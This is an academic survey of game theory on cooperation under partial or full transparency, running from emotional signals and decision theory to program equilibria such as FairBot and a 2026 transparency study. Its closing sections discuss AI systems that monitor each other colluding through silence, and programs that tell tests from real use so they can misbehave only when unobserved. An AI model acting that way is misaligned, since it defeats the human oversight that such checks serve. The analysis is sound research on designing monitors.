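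In the Prisoner's Dilemma with dollar payoffs, defecting always earns a dollar more. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating a cooperative partner, and who would pay $1.50 to avoid the feeling, prefers to cooperate with such a partner. Guilt has changed what she wants, so unlike Gauthier's cooperator, she does not have to hold herself back from doing what she most wants. But her conscience can make her money only if others can detect it. Otherwise she loses money by passing up chances to cheat and gets no extra trust in return.

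They also need a reason to believe what they see, because a cheat would like to look honest too. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank argued that a signal can remain informative, even if imperfect, when it is hard to fake. Rival toads judge each other's size by the depth of their croaks, and a small toad cannot easily produce a deep one. Frank thought that emotional expressions work in a similar way, because they involve changes in voice and colouring, and facial muscles that few people can control at will. He later tested the idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan by letting strangers talk before they played a one-shot game.

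Frank also argued that honest and dishonest people can coexist indefinitely if judging character takes effort. Suppose a careful look at a stranger costs 50 cents in time and trouble, and anyone who takes one can find an honest partner. An honest person who looks carefully gets $2 less 50 cents, or $1.50. One who trusts the first person she meets gets, on average, $2 times the share of honest people in the population. So looking carefully is worthwhile only if that share is below 75 per cent.

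If more than 75 per cent of people are honest, nobody checks whether a partner is honest. Cheats then meet honest partners as often as anyone else does and earn a dollar more than honest people, so their numbers grow. If fewer than 75 per cent are honest, honest people check carefully and deal only with one another, earning $1.50 each. Cheats can deal only with other cheats and earn $1 each, so their numbers shrink. The share of honest people therefore tends to return to 75 per cent.

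In Gauthier's model, by contrast, a population near the threshold tends to move away from it. This is because Gauthier treated q, the chance of being fooled, as fixed, whereas in Frank's account people become harder to fool when there are more cheats. Honest people can never drive out the cheats in Frank's account, because they look less carefully when cheats are rare. Cheaper scrutiny raises the share of honest people: if a careful look cost 10 cents, the population would settle at around 95 per cent honest. If it cost more than a dollar, honest people would do better to defect against everyone than to pay for it.

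### Players who expect to give themselves away

Gauthier and Frank both wrote about lasting traits. A person might instead give away only a single decision, for example by looking guilty when he had meant to cooperate but changes his mind. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pass (2013) call a player "translucent" if he believes that others may respond if he switches strategies.

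Halpern and Pass give the example of two large firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued carries a large penalty, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board behind closed doors, but the decision may leak. If a firm believes that the other would find out and sue in return, suing is a mistake whenever the chance of a leak times the penalty exceeds the reward. With an invented reward of $1 million and penalty of $20 million, a chance of a leak above 5 per cent is enough to deter it from suing. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

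Standard game theory cannot represent this reasoning, because it assumes that a player's beliefs about what others will do stay the same whichever strategy he considers. Halpern and Pass let a player hold different beliefs for each strategy he might switch to. A strategy is then rational if he expects to do at least as well with it as he would by switching to any other, taking into account what he believes others would do if he switched.

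Their main theorem concerns rational players who believe that the others would still be rational even if they themselves switched strategies, believe that the others believe this, and so on. Such players can use any strategy that survives repeated elimination. Each round removes every strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative, and the rounds continue until there is nothing left to remove. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can earn $2 and defecting can earn as little as $1, so cooperation survives. Defection also survives, so the theory allows cooperation but does not predict it. If players believe that switching would have no effect on anyone else, only defection is left.

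Whether a player gains by cooperating depends on how likely he thinks it is that his partner would detect a plan to defect. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives his partner a benefit b, where b is greater than c. The player intends to cooperate. He believes that his partner will cooperate with probability β, and that if he switched to defecting, she would notice with probability α and defect as well.

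1. If he cooperates, he pays c and receives b with probability β, so he expects βb − c.
2. If he defects, he pays nothing. He receives b only if his partner was going to cooperate and does not notice, so he expects (1 − α)βb.
3. Cooperating is better if βb − c > (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to αβb > c.

Cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of detection, times the chance β that the partner cooperates, times the benefit exceeds the cost. If the benefit is 3, the cost is 1 and β is 60 per cent, the chance of detection must be more than 1/1.8, or about 56 per cent, which is a lot to expect from reading faces. If the benefit rises to 10, about 17 per cent is enough. If the benefit is 3 and β is below one third, even certain detection would not make cooperation worthwhile, because the expected benefit lost through detection would be smaller than the cost of cooperating.

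The condition correctly implies that people cooperate more when the benefit is large compared with the cost. Capraro and Halpern derived similar conditions for other games. In a public goods game, each of N people has a dollar and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot returns ρ dollars to each member. Contributing pays if αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ. The model predicts that larger groups will find it easier to cooperate, because more people might respond to a defection. If ρ is one half and β is 60 per cent, each member of a group of five needs to think detection at least 42 per cent likely, compared with 17 per cent in a group of eleven. When firms compete on price, by contrast, the model predicts that larger groups will find it harder to cooperate. Both predictions match the experiments that Capraro and Halpern cite.

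These conditions depend only on what the player believes. He will still cooperate if he thinks his partner can read him and will respond, even if she can't or won't. Capraro and Halpern need this feature of the model because many of the experiments they want to explain involve anonymous strangers who interact by computer and can't see each other. They suggest that people are used to being partly visible in everyday life and still believe they are visible in the laboratory, where that belief is arguably out of place. They cite findings that people overestimate how well others can read their feelings, and that pictures of watching eyes affect how much people give and how much litter they drop.

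The model can also explain a puzzling result from Shafir and Tversky. In their experiment, 63 per cent of people defected when they did not know the other player's move, but 90 per cent defected when they did. A translucent player who already knows his partner's move has no reason to cooperate, since his partner can no longer respond. The one in ten who still cooperated must have had some other motive. Capraro and Halpern accept that several factors probably contribute to cooperation. They also point out that a model by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever does worst, fits all the same regularities in these games. Measuring α directly would help decide between the explanations, but Capraro and Halpern left that to future experiments.

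A player who cooperates only because he wrongly believes that others can see his disposition may keep cooperating for longer than one might expect. His belief is about what would happen if he defected, and if he always cooperates, he never finds out. He may learn about β by seeing that his partners usually cooperate, but he learns nothing about α. A player who defects a few times and gets away with it will quickly discover his mistake, and so may one who is told that the others can't see his disposition. A partner deciding whether to trust a player therefore benefits from knowing whether he thinks his disposition is visible, even if she can't read his face.

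### Parfit's hitchhiker

Benefiting from looking trustworthy is different from having a reason to keep a promise after the benefit has arrived. Derek Parfit separated the two in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of a stranded traveller who cannot lie convincingly. Yudkowsky and Soares added numbers to the case in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A traveller is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy.

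If the driver is right 99 per cent of the time about both travellers who will pay and those who will not, a payer gets a lift 99 per cent of the time and has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. A non-payer gets a lift only 1 per cent of the time and has an expected loss of $990,000. Paying is the better policy if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent. Yet once a traveller has reached the city, he is safe whether or not he pays, and paying only makes him $1,000 poorer.

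| Approach | In the city | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Keep the money | Paying cannot bring about a rescue that has already happened |
| Evidential decision theory | Keep the money | He knows he is safe, so paying is only news that he is $1,000 poorer |
| Gauthier's disposition-based view | Pay | It was rational to become someone who keeps such promises, so it is rational to act as such a person does |
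| Functional decision theory | Pay | The driver's prediction depended on what his way of deciding would recommend here |

A causal or evidential reasoner who knows himself cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves him behind. He would bind himself in advance if he could, for instance by giving a friend the money to hand over. Without such a device, wanting to be trustworthy does not help him, because he knows he will see no reason to pay once he reaches the cash machine. Capraro and Halpern's model does not solve his problem, because the driver has already made her move by the time he is in the city, so fear of detection gives him no reason to pay.

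Gauthier's answer depends on a two-part argument, which MacIntosh sets out in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989). It is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed, and once someone has acquired it, acting on it is rational too. Critics accept the first claim but deny that the second follows. Parfit used an example from Thomas Schelling in which an armed robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier's argument also has unwelcome results for dispositions to carry out threats. If it is rational to become visibly vengeful, it would also be rational to take revenge after deterrence has failed, even when doing so is ruinous.

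Even if it was rational to adopt the disposition in the desert, it may be rational to drop it in the city, once the traveller has had the ride. A disposition that the traveller can drop at will should not reassure the driver. The emotions Frank describes are more useful because people cannot easily switch them off. A traveller who would find the guilt worse than losing $1,000 prefers to pay, and paying is then rational on all four approaches.

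Yudkowsky and Soares reached Gauthier's verdict without requiring the traveller to adopt anything in advance, and they include Gauthier's later work among the forerunners of their theory, functional decision theory. The theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that turns beliefs and goals into an action. The agent asks which output would have the best results across every place where someone has computed or accurately modelled the function, rather than what this particular act will cause.

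They compare this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and one displays 7336, so will the other. Similarly, the driver decided by modelling how the traveller would reason in the city. If he imagines refusing to pay, he must also imagine that her model of him refused and that she drove away, whereas if he imagines paying, he must imagine that she picked him up. He prefers being picked up and paying, so he pays.

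Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for this. First, if it would be rational to bind oneself to pay, it should be rational to behave predictably as if one had. Second, a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet evidential reasoners would sometimes pay not to find out that they are already safe. Their third and main argument is that agents of this kind end up richer, and that a parent would want their child to reason this way. Causal theorists reply that a disposition can be rational even when the act is not. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the best theory of rational choice should not advise people to stop using it.

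The main weakness of functional decision theory, which its inventors acknowledge, is that it relies on reasoning about impossibilities. If a function outputs "pay" for a given input, it logically must do so, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. To compare the options, the traveller has to imagine what would follow if the function had a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, and point out that mathematicians readily reason about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

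Functional decision theory supports keeping one's word only to the extent that the other person's trust depends on the decision itself. A real driver might instead pick up people with open, pleasant faces. The traveller would have the same face whatever he decided in the city, so his case would be like the smoking lesion, and the theory would recommend keeping the money.

### Mimics

All of these arguments assume that other people can partly see a person's disposition or intentions. Ken Binmore, a game theorist who criticised Gauthier at length in *Playing Fair* (1994), calls this reliance on transparent dispositions a fallacy. The argument works only if people can commit in advance to how they will play and others can tell when they have done so. Binmore doubts both, and a theory that assumes them leaves the hard part of cooperation unexplained. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player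 does best by looking like a cooperator and defecting.

A model by the economist Arthur Robson shows what can happen if such people appear. In *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990), he imagined a population in which everyone defects, until a mutation produces individuals who give a new signal, a "secret handshake". They cooperate with anyone who gives it back and defect against everyone else. In time, a further mutation may produce mimics, who give the handshake and then defect. The dollar payoffs for each type are as follows:

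| | Meets a defector | Meets a handshaker | Meets a mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector gets** | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| **Handshaker gets** | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| **Mimic gets** | $1 | $3 | $1 |

Handshakers do as well as defectors against defectors and better against each other, so they spread. Unlike Gauthier's cooperators, they can start spreading while rare, because defectors cannot yet give the signal and so never fool them. Once mimics arrive, they do as well as handshakers against defectors and better against every other type. The mimics take over, everyone defects again, and the handshake no longer carries any information. A new signal could start another round of cooperation, which would end the same way.

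The result is different in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag is the best response to a partner who will do the same. A population stuck hunting hares can use a handshake to switch to stags, and the switch can last. Someone who gives the handshake and then hunts a hare gets only a hare when he could have shared a stag. Mimicry is therefore a problem when people gain by betraying a trusting partner, but not when they only need to be sure that others will join in.

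In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how outcomes depend on whether people can see one another's preferences. In their model, people act on their preferences, but a preference such as enjoying cooperation spreads, through imitation or inheritance, only if it makes the people who have it materially better off. If people can see one another's preferences perfectly, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out a population of defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If preferences are invisible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no player could gain materially by changing strategy alone. The only such equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. For outcomes in which people do not randomise, both results still hold if visibility is slightly less than perfect or slightly more than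 zero.

This confirms that visible preferences can support cooperation, but it does not answer Binmore. Observers in the model either see the preferences themselves or, with some probability, see nothing. They never see a mimic's false signal, so the model cannot explain why the signals people rely on would stay accurate.

Frank replies that some signals cost more to copy than the mimic would gain. In a population of cooperators, a mimic earns $3 minus the cost of keeping up the act, while an honest person earns $2, so faking pays only if the act costs less than $1. Frank does not need every fake to fail, since his mixed population already contains cheats. Gauthier accepted that conditional cooperators must become good at detecting other people's dispositions to benefit from their own. Their skill may improve as mimics get better at faking, but it may not keep pace.

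A signal might also be reliable because the same feeling produces it and keeps the person honest. If dread of cheating a friend both stops someone from doing so and makes her blush at the thought, a mimic would have to blush without feeling the dread. How hard that is, and for how many people, depends on the human body and cannot be worked out from game theory.

The effort of faking honesty is less of a deterrent as the stakes rise. Suppose a man finds it worth the effort to appear honest for an evening only if he gains at least $50. If he borrows a dollar, his honest manner is good evidence that he will repay it. If betrayal would gain him $1,000, faking is worth the effort, so his manner is weak evidence that he will repay. Visible dispositions therefore protect small exchanges better than large ones, unless feigning honesty becomes much harder when there is more to gain, perhaps because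 fear of failure makes a liar nervous.

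## Cooperation between programs that see each other's code in full or in part

Even good judges of character see only signs of a disposition, which a mimic can copy. Software allows a more direct check, because one program can read the code that determines another's action. Under full transparency, each agent can read the other's exact source code before acting, and a program written to betray its partner must contain instructions to do so. This assumes that the code shown is the code that will run, which requires separate methods to prove.

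### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of programs that read each other's code to Binmore, the critic of Gauthier. In the 1980s he imagined players as computing machines that exchange descriptions of themselves before a game, though he still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard form in 2004. Two people each submit a program to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns a move, and the two people collect the payoffs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person would gain by submitting a different one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the same model to institutions, since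 one company can read another's bylaws.

The simplest cooperative program, which Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described in the 1980s, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both people submit it, they get $2 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most $1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

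Causal decision theorists can accept this result because a player who submits a different program causes the other program to act differently, whereas a player facing a psychological twin cannot affect the twin's choice.

The arrangement is brittle, however, because each program checks only the other's source code, not the policy a player cares about. Two people who write this program independently will probably choose different variable names or comments, and their programs will then defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The players could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but someone would first have to work out which programs belong on it.

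### Programs that look for a proof

Vladimir Slepnev proposed the program that Barasz and colleagues published under the name FairBot. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs encoded as numbers.

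No computer could search every possible proof, so Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot that checks all proofs of up to k characters. Rice's theorem rules out a method for predicting every program, but FairBot works without one because it defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate.

FairBot's move is easy to work out against some opponents. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided that k is large enough to fit the short proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because no proof exists that such a program will cooperate.

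When FairBot meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This is harder to see because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so any such proof seems to have to contain another proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95 per cent predicted that the search would fail and the program would defect.

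The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that whenever Peano arithmetic can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" for a statement C, it can also prove C itself. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because we expect everything provable to be true.

Let C be the statement that both copies of FairBot cooperate. If C has a proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. Anyone can verify this implication by reading the code, and it can also be proved in Peano arithmetic. The condition of Löb's theorem therefore holds, so C has a proof. Both copies find it and cooperate.

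The proof of Löb's theorem shows how a finite argument avoids the regress. It uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then both copies cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The argument, which we can also carry out within Peano arithmetic, then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then "if Ψ has a proof, both copies cooperate" has a proof too, because it is equivalent to Ψ.
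2. If Ψ has a proof, we can also prove that it has one, by writing the proof out and checking it. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
3. The copies find this proof and cooperate.
4. We have now shown that if Ψ has a proof, both copies cooperate. That is exactly what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 gives a proof that both copies cooperate, and they find it.

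This version ignores the limit on length, but Critch proved in 2019 that a similar theorem holds for proofs of limited length.

FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself whose code looks quite different. Each version cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies to the statement "both versions cooperate". The two versions can use different programming languages and, within limits, different axioms.

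### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if it has found a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, the opponent will in fact cooperate. FairBot's opponent therefore cannot earn the $3 for defecting alone and can get at most $2. Two FairBots earn $2 each, so they form a program equilibrium.

A program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect seems kinder than FairBot, but it does worse against a copy of itself. Löb's theorem applies to the statement that both copies defect, because a proof of that statement would make both defect. Critch and colleagues showed that they do defect when k, the limit on proof length, is large. They suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first switch from this lenient rule to FairBot's.

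Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this lenient program meets FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers the question using a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and the lenient program cooperates.

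FairBot defects against a cooperative program if the code is too complicated for it to find a proof, so an agent must be easy to understand as well as trustworthy to get FairBot's cooperation. The search is also very slow, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues answer that the proofs can be searched in any order, so both programs will finish in a fraction of a second if the programmers put the proof of mutual cooperation first. This works well when the programmers know what sort of opponent to expect, but the more they rely on this knowledge, the closer they come to needing a prior agreement, as the exact-copy program does.

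Critch and colleagues also suggest that institutions could use the same circular reasoning. Suppose two firms each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and each firm's inspectors have confirmed the other's policy. A signed statement that both firms will cooperate would then be self-fulfilling, even without a penalty for breaking it. The suggestion relies on each firm's staff drawing the right conclusion and following the policy, which is hard for an organisation to ensure.

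### Programs that run each other

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. If both programs try this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates without checking with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as the input and copies the result.

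Suppose two copies meet and ε is 5 per cent. Each time one program runs the other, the chain has a 5 per cent chance of stopping, so it stops after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running the other. Each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran, so they all cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, except that each program copies its opponent's move from a simulated game instead of the previous round.

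Cooperating unconditionally with probability ε makes Oesterheld's program slightly exploitable. When ε is 5 per cent, it earns an average of 95 cents against a program that always defects, whereas FairBot would earn $1. The defector earns $3 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε dollars, or $1.10 in this case. It could have earned $2 by cooperating, and cooperation remains the better choice as long as ε is below one half, so opponents have no reason to exploit the program.

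Simulation also defeats mimics in this model. The opponent's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave well in one and badly in the other, except by chance.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The simulating program copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would in turn make the simulating program cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies again. Two programmers can therefore choose different methods without prior agreement and still benefit from cooperating, whereas the exact-copy program defects against both FairBot and the simulating program.

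Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider simulation more practical than proof (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2025), because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, while a simulating program only has to run the network. They also note that Oesterheld's original program does not work in general with three or more players.

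### What full transparency does not guarantee

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when everyone can read everyone else's code. If one player submits a program that always defects, nothing the other submits will change its move, so the other can do no better than to defect as well. Duclaux and colleagues show more generally that any equilibrium of the ordinary game in which the players do not randomise is also a program equilibrium. Transparency adds cooperative equilibria, but players still need some reason to end up in one of them rather than in mutual defection.

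Full transparency is dangerous for a program that always cooperates. FairBot cooperates with it, but Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, because FairBot could have earned another dollar by defecting. They designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for this test, because it often has to prove that the opponent's search for a proof would fail, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that without assuming that it is free of contradictions.

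| | Meets an exact copy | Meets a rewritten version of itself | Meets a program that always defects | Meets a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Simulating program, ε = 5%** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates 5% of the time | Cooperates |

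Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, whatever she does. Formally, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks she should infect her friends to repay the virus. The example shows that cooperating with everything that cooperates would be absurd. It is less convincing when the unconditional cooperator is a generous person, whose welfare matters in a way a virus's does not.

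Cooperation between readable programs need not be fair either. Suppose Anna's program cooperates three times in four and Ben's cooperates every time, but each defects if the other's text is not the expected one. Anna earns $2.25 on average and Ben earns $1.50. Ben would prefer an equal split, but either player who submits a different program gets at most $1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Many other bargains are possible, and the players have to settle by some other means which one to write into their programs.

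No program is the best one to submit, because for any program, somebody can write another that defects against it and cooperates with all the rest. People who can read a program's code can punish any feature they dislike, even if it doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They answered "no, not yet", because the model depends on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require impossibly long computations. They also thought that people's ability to read each other only very slightly resembles access to each other's code.

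### Programs with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs know less about each other. In their model, a program receives a belief, which is a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. The belief depends on which program the opponent actually is, but it usually assigns some probability to other programs too.

Given this belief, a program works out whether it would cooperate with each candidate if it were certain of facing it. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a required level of confidence. For example, suppose FairBot's belief gives 60 per cent to another FairBot, 25 per cent to an unconditional cooperator and 15 per cent to an unconditional defector. FairBot would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 85 per cent. It therefore cooperates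 if the required confidence is 80 per cent and defects if it is 90 per cent. If it cooperates, it may be facing the defector, so it is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation.

The experiment used eight programs:

| Program | Rule when it knows its opponent |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot |
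| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
| DupocBot | FairBot with a limit on proof length |
| CupodBot | The lenient program, which defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect |

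The payoffs were 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the result of every pairing and checked the proofs with Lean, software for verifying mathematics. They then calculated all the equilibria, including those in which players choose between programs at random.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Mutual cooperation is certain in the first group and never happens in the second. The third group is a single equilibrium in which mutual cooperation has probability 11/18. In every equilibrium where mutual cooperation is certain, both players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

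Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations to find out which equilibrium each would reach. Each population started with a random mixture of the eight programs, and a program became more common whenever it earned more than the average. All the populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955. These two earn as much as FairBot once the exploiters have disappeared, but they could not keep the exploiters out on their own. For example, DefectBot could invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot a population of TitForTatBots.

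### How much transparency cooperation needed

Duclaux and colleagues then made the programs harder to tell apart, using two types of signal. With behavioural signals, two programs are easy to confuse if they make the same move against most of the eight opponents. With code-similarity signals, they are easy to confuse if a few edits would turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other. In both cases, most of the belief's probability is on the actual opponent and programs that resemble it.

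Transparency is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. If B is the opponent's program, S the signal and H the uncertainty in bits, then

transparency = 1 − H(B | S) / H(B).

With eight equally likely programs, H(B) is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify one of them. A transparency of 0 means the signal is useless, and 1 means it always identifies the opponent. At 0.48, an average of about 1.56 bits of uncertainty remains, roughly the same as with three equally likely programs.

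The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed:

| Required confidence | Behavioural signals | Code-similarity signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a required confidence of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled between programs and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

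Programs that required more confidence before cooperating needed more information, and those that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. A required confidence of 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.07, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven programs instead of eight. Code similarity was the more useful signal for programs with low confidence requirements, and behaviour was more useful for those with high ones.

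These figures depend heavily on how the programs use their beliefs. Whenever transparency is above zero, a program's belief gives the highest probability to its actual opponent, so a program that picked the most likely candidate would identify its opponent every time, even at a transparency of 0.07. The programs in the experiment add up probabilities instead. The thresholds therefore describe how this rule performs, and a better rule might sustain cooperation with much less transparency.

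The results for two of the 36 pairings also depend on an assumption about the length of proofs. DBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot would defect against DefectBot after failing to find a proof. To cooperate with DBot, FairBot has to prove that this search would fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof would fit within its limit. The same difficulty arises with EBot. The thresholds in the table assume that the proof does not fit. If it does, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher levels of required confidence, fully cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

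The study is a preprint, and its library is small enough that one new program can change the results. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs under full transparency, one of which cooperated with everything except FairBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent. The effect is small, but eight or ten short programs cannot represent everything a programmer might submit. The signals are also artificial, because real observers do not receive a correct list of possible opponents with a probability for each. The general pattern, that more cautious agents need more information before they cooperate, is more credible than any particular figure.

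### Changes that the other player cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues proved one result that does not depend on the choice of library. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit and any belief it might receive, she could replace the program with one that makes any move she likes and looks exactly the same to her opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria without randomisation lead to exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game's equilibria without randomisation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

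To see why, suppose Anna and Ben have submitted programs that cooperate with each other. Anna can replace hers with one that defects but looks the same to Ben's program. Ben's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Anna earns $3 instead of $2. The original pair was not an equilibrium. In any other game, a player who can change her move unseen will also do so unless it is already her best reply to the other's move. If both players' moves are best replies to each other, they form an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Conversely, any such equilibrium survives, because the players can submit programs that always make those moves, whatever belief they receive.

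One player who can change their program unseen is enough to rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Anna can do this and Ben cannot, then by the same argument Anna will defect in any equilibrium without randomisation. Ben then does best to defect as well, even though Anna can read his program.

The theorem makes Binmore's objection to Gauthier precise, since a perfect mimic is a person who can deviate without being detected. Frank in effect replies that some people cannot deviate undetected.

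The theorem also shows that what the information is about matters more than how much of it there is. Suppose Anna learns who wrote Ben's program, when and in what language. If the same author could have written either a faithful or a treacherous program on that day in that language, she has learned nothing that would support cooperation. A single fact that ruled out treachery would be more useful. The other program must also respond to a change, not just be able to detect it. In the experiment, every program produced a different belief at a transparency of 0.47, so every change was detectable in principle, yet programs that required a confidence of 0.8 had no cooperative equilibrium.

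Duclaux and colleagues apply the idea to black-box testing. A program's owner can change its behaviour on every input outside the test set without affecting the test results, so testing deters betrayal only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real interaction.

Oesterheld's simulating program succeeds where a fixed set of tests may fail because it tests its opponent on the same input that the opponent will receive in the game. An employer or a customer can seldom test a program this way. For example, giving a program control of a simulated bank account may differ in many small ways from giving it control of a real one.

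### Cooperation against a third party

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefits both players, but it may harm people outside the game. For example, two shops whose pricing programs can read each other's code might use FairBot's rule to keep their prices high. Each program would charge the high price only if it could prove that the other would too. Their customers would be better off if the programs couldn't read each other's code.

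Duclaux and colleagues had a similar problem in mind. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to check another's work or argue against it. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would prefer that neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means silence. Duclaux and colleagues call this silence collusion and treat transparency as something the designer can control. Their results imply that a designer who wants the systems to report each other should limit what they can learn about one another, while still giving each enough information about the other's work to check it.

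## Proving that an agent is trustworthy without showing its code

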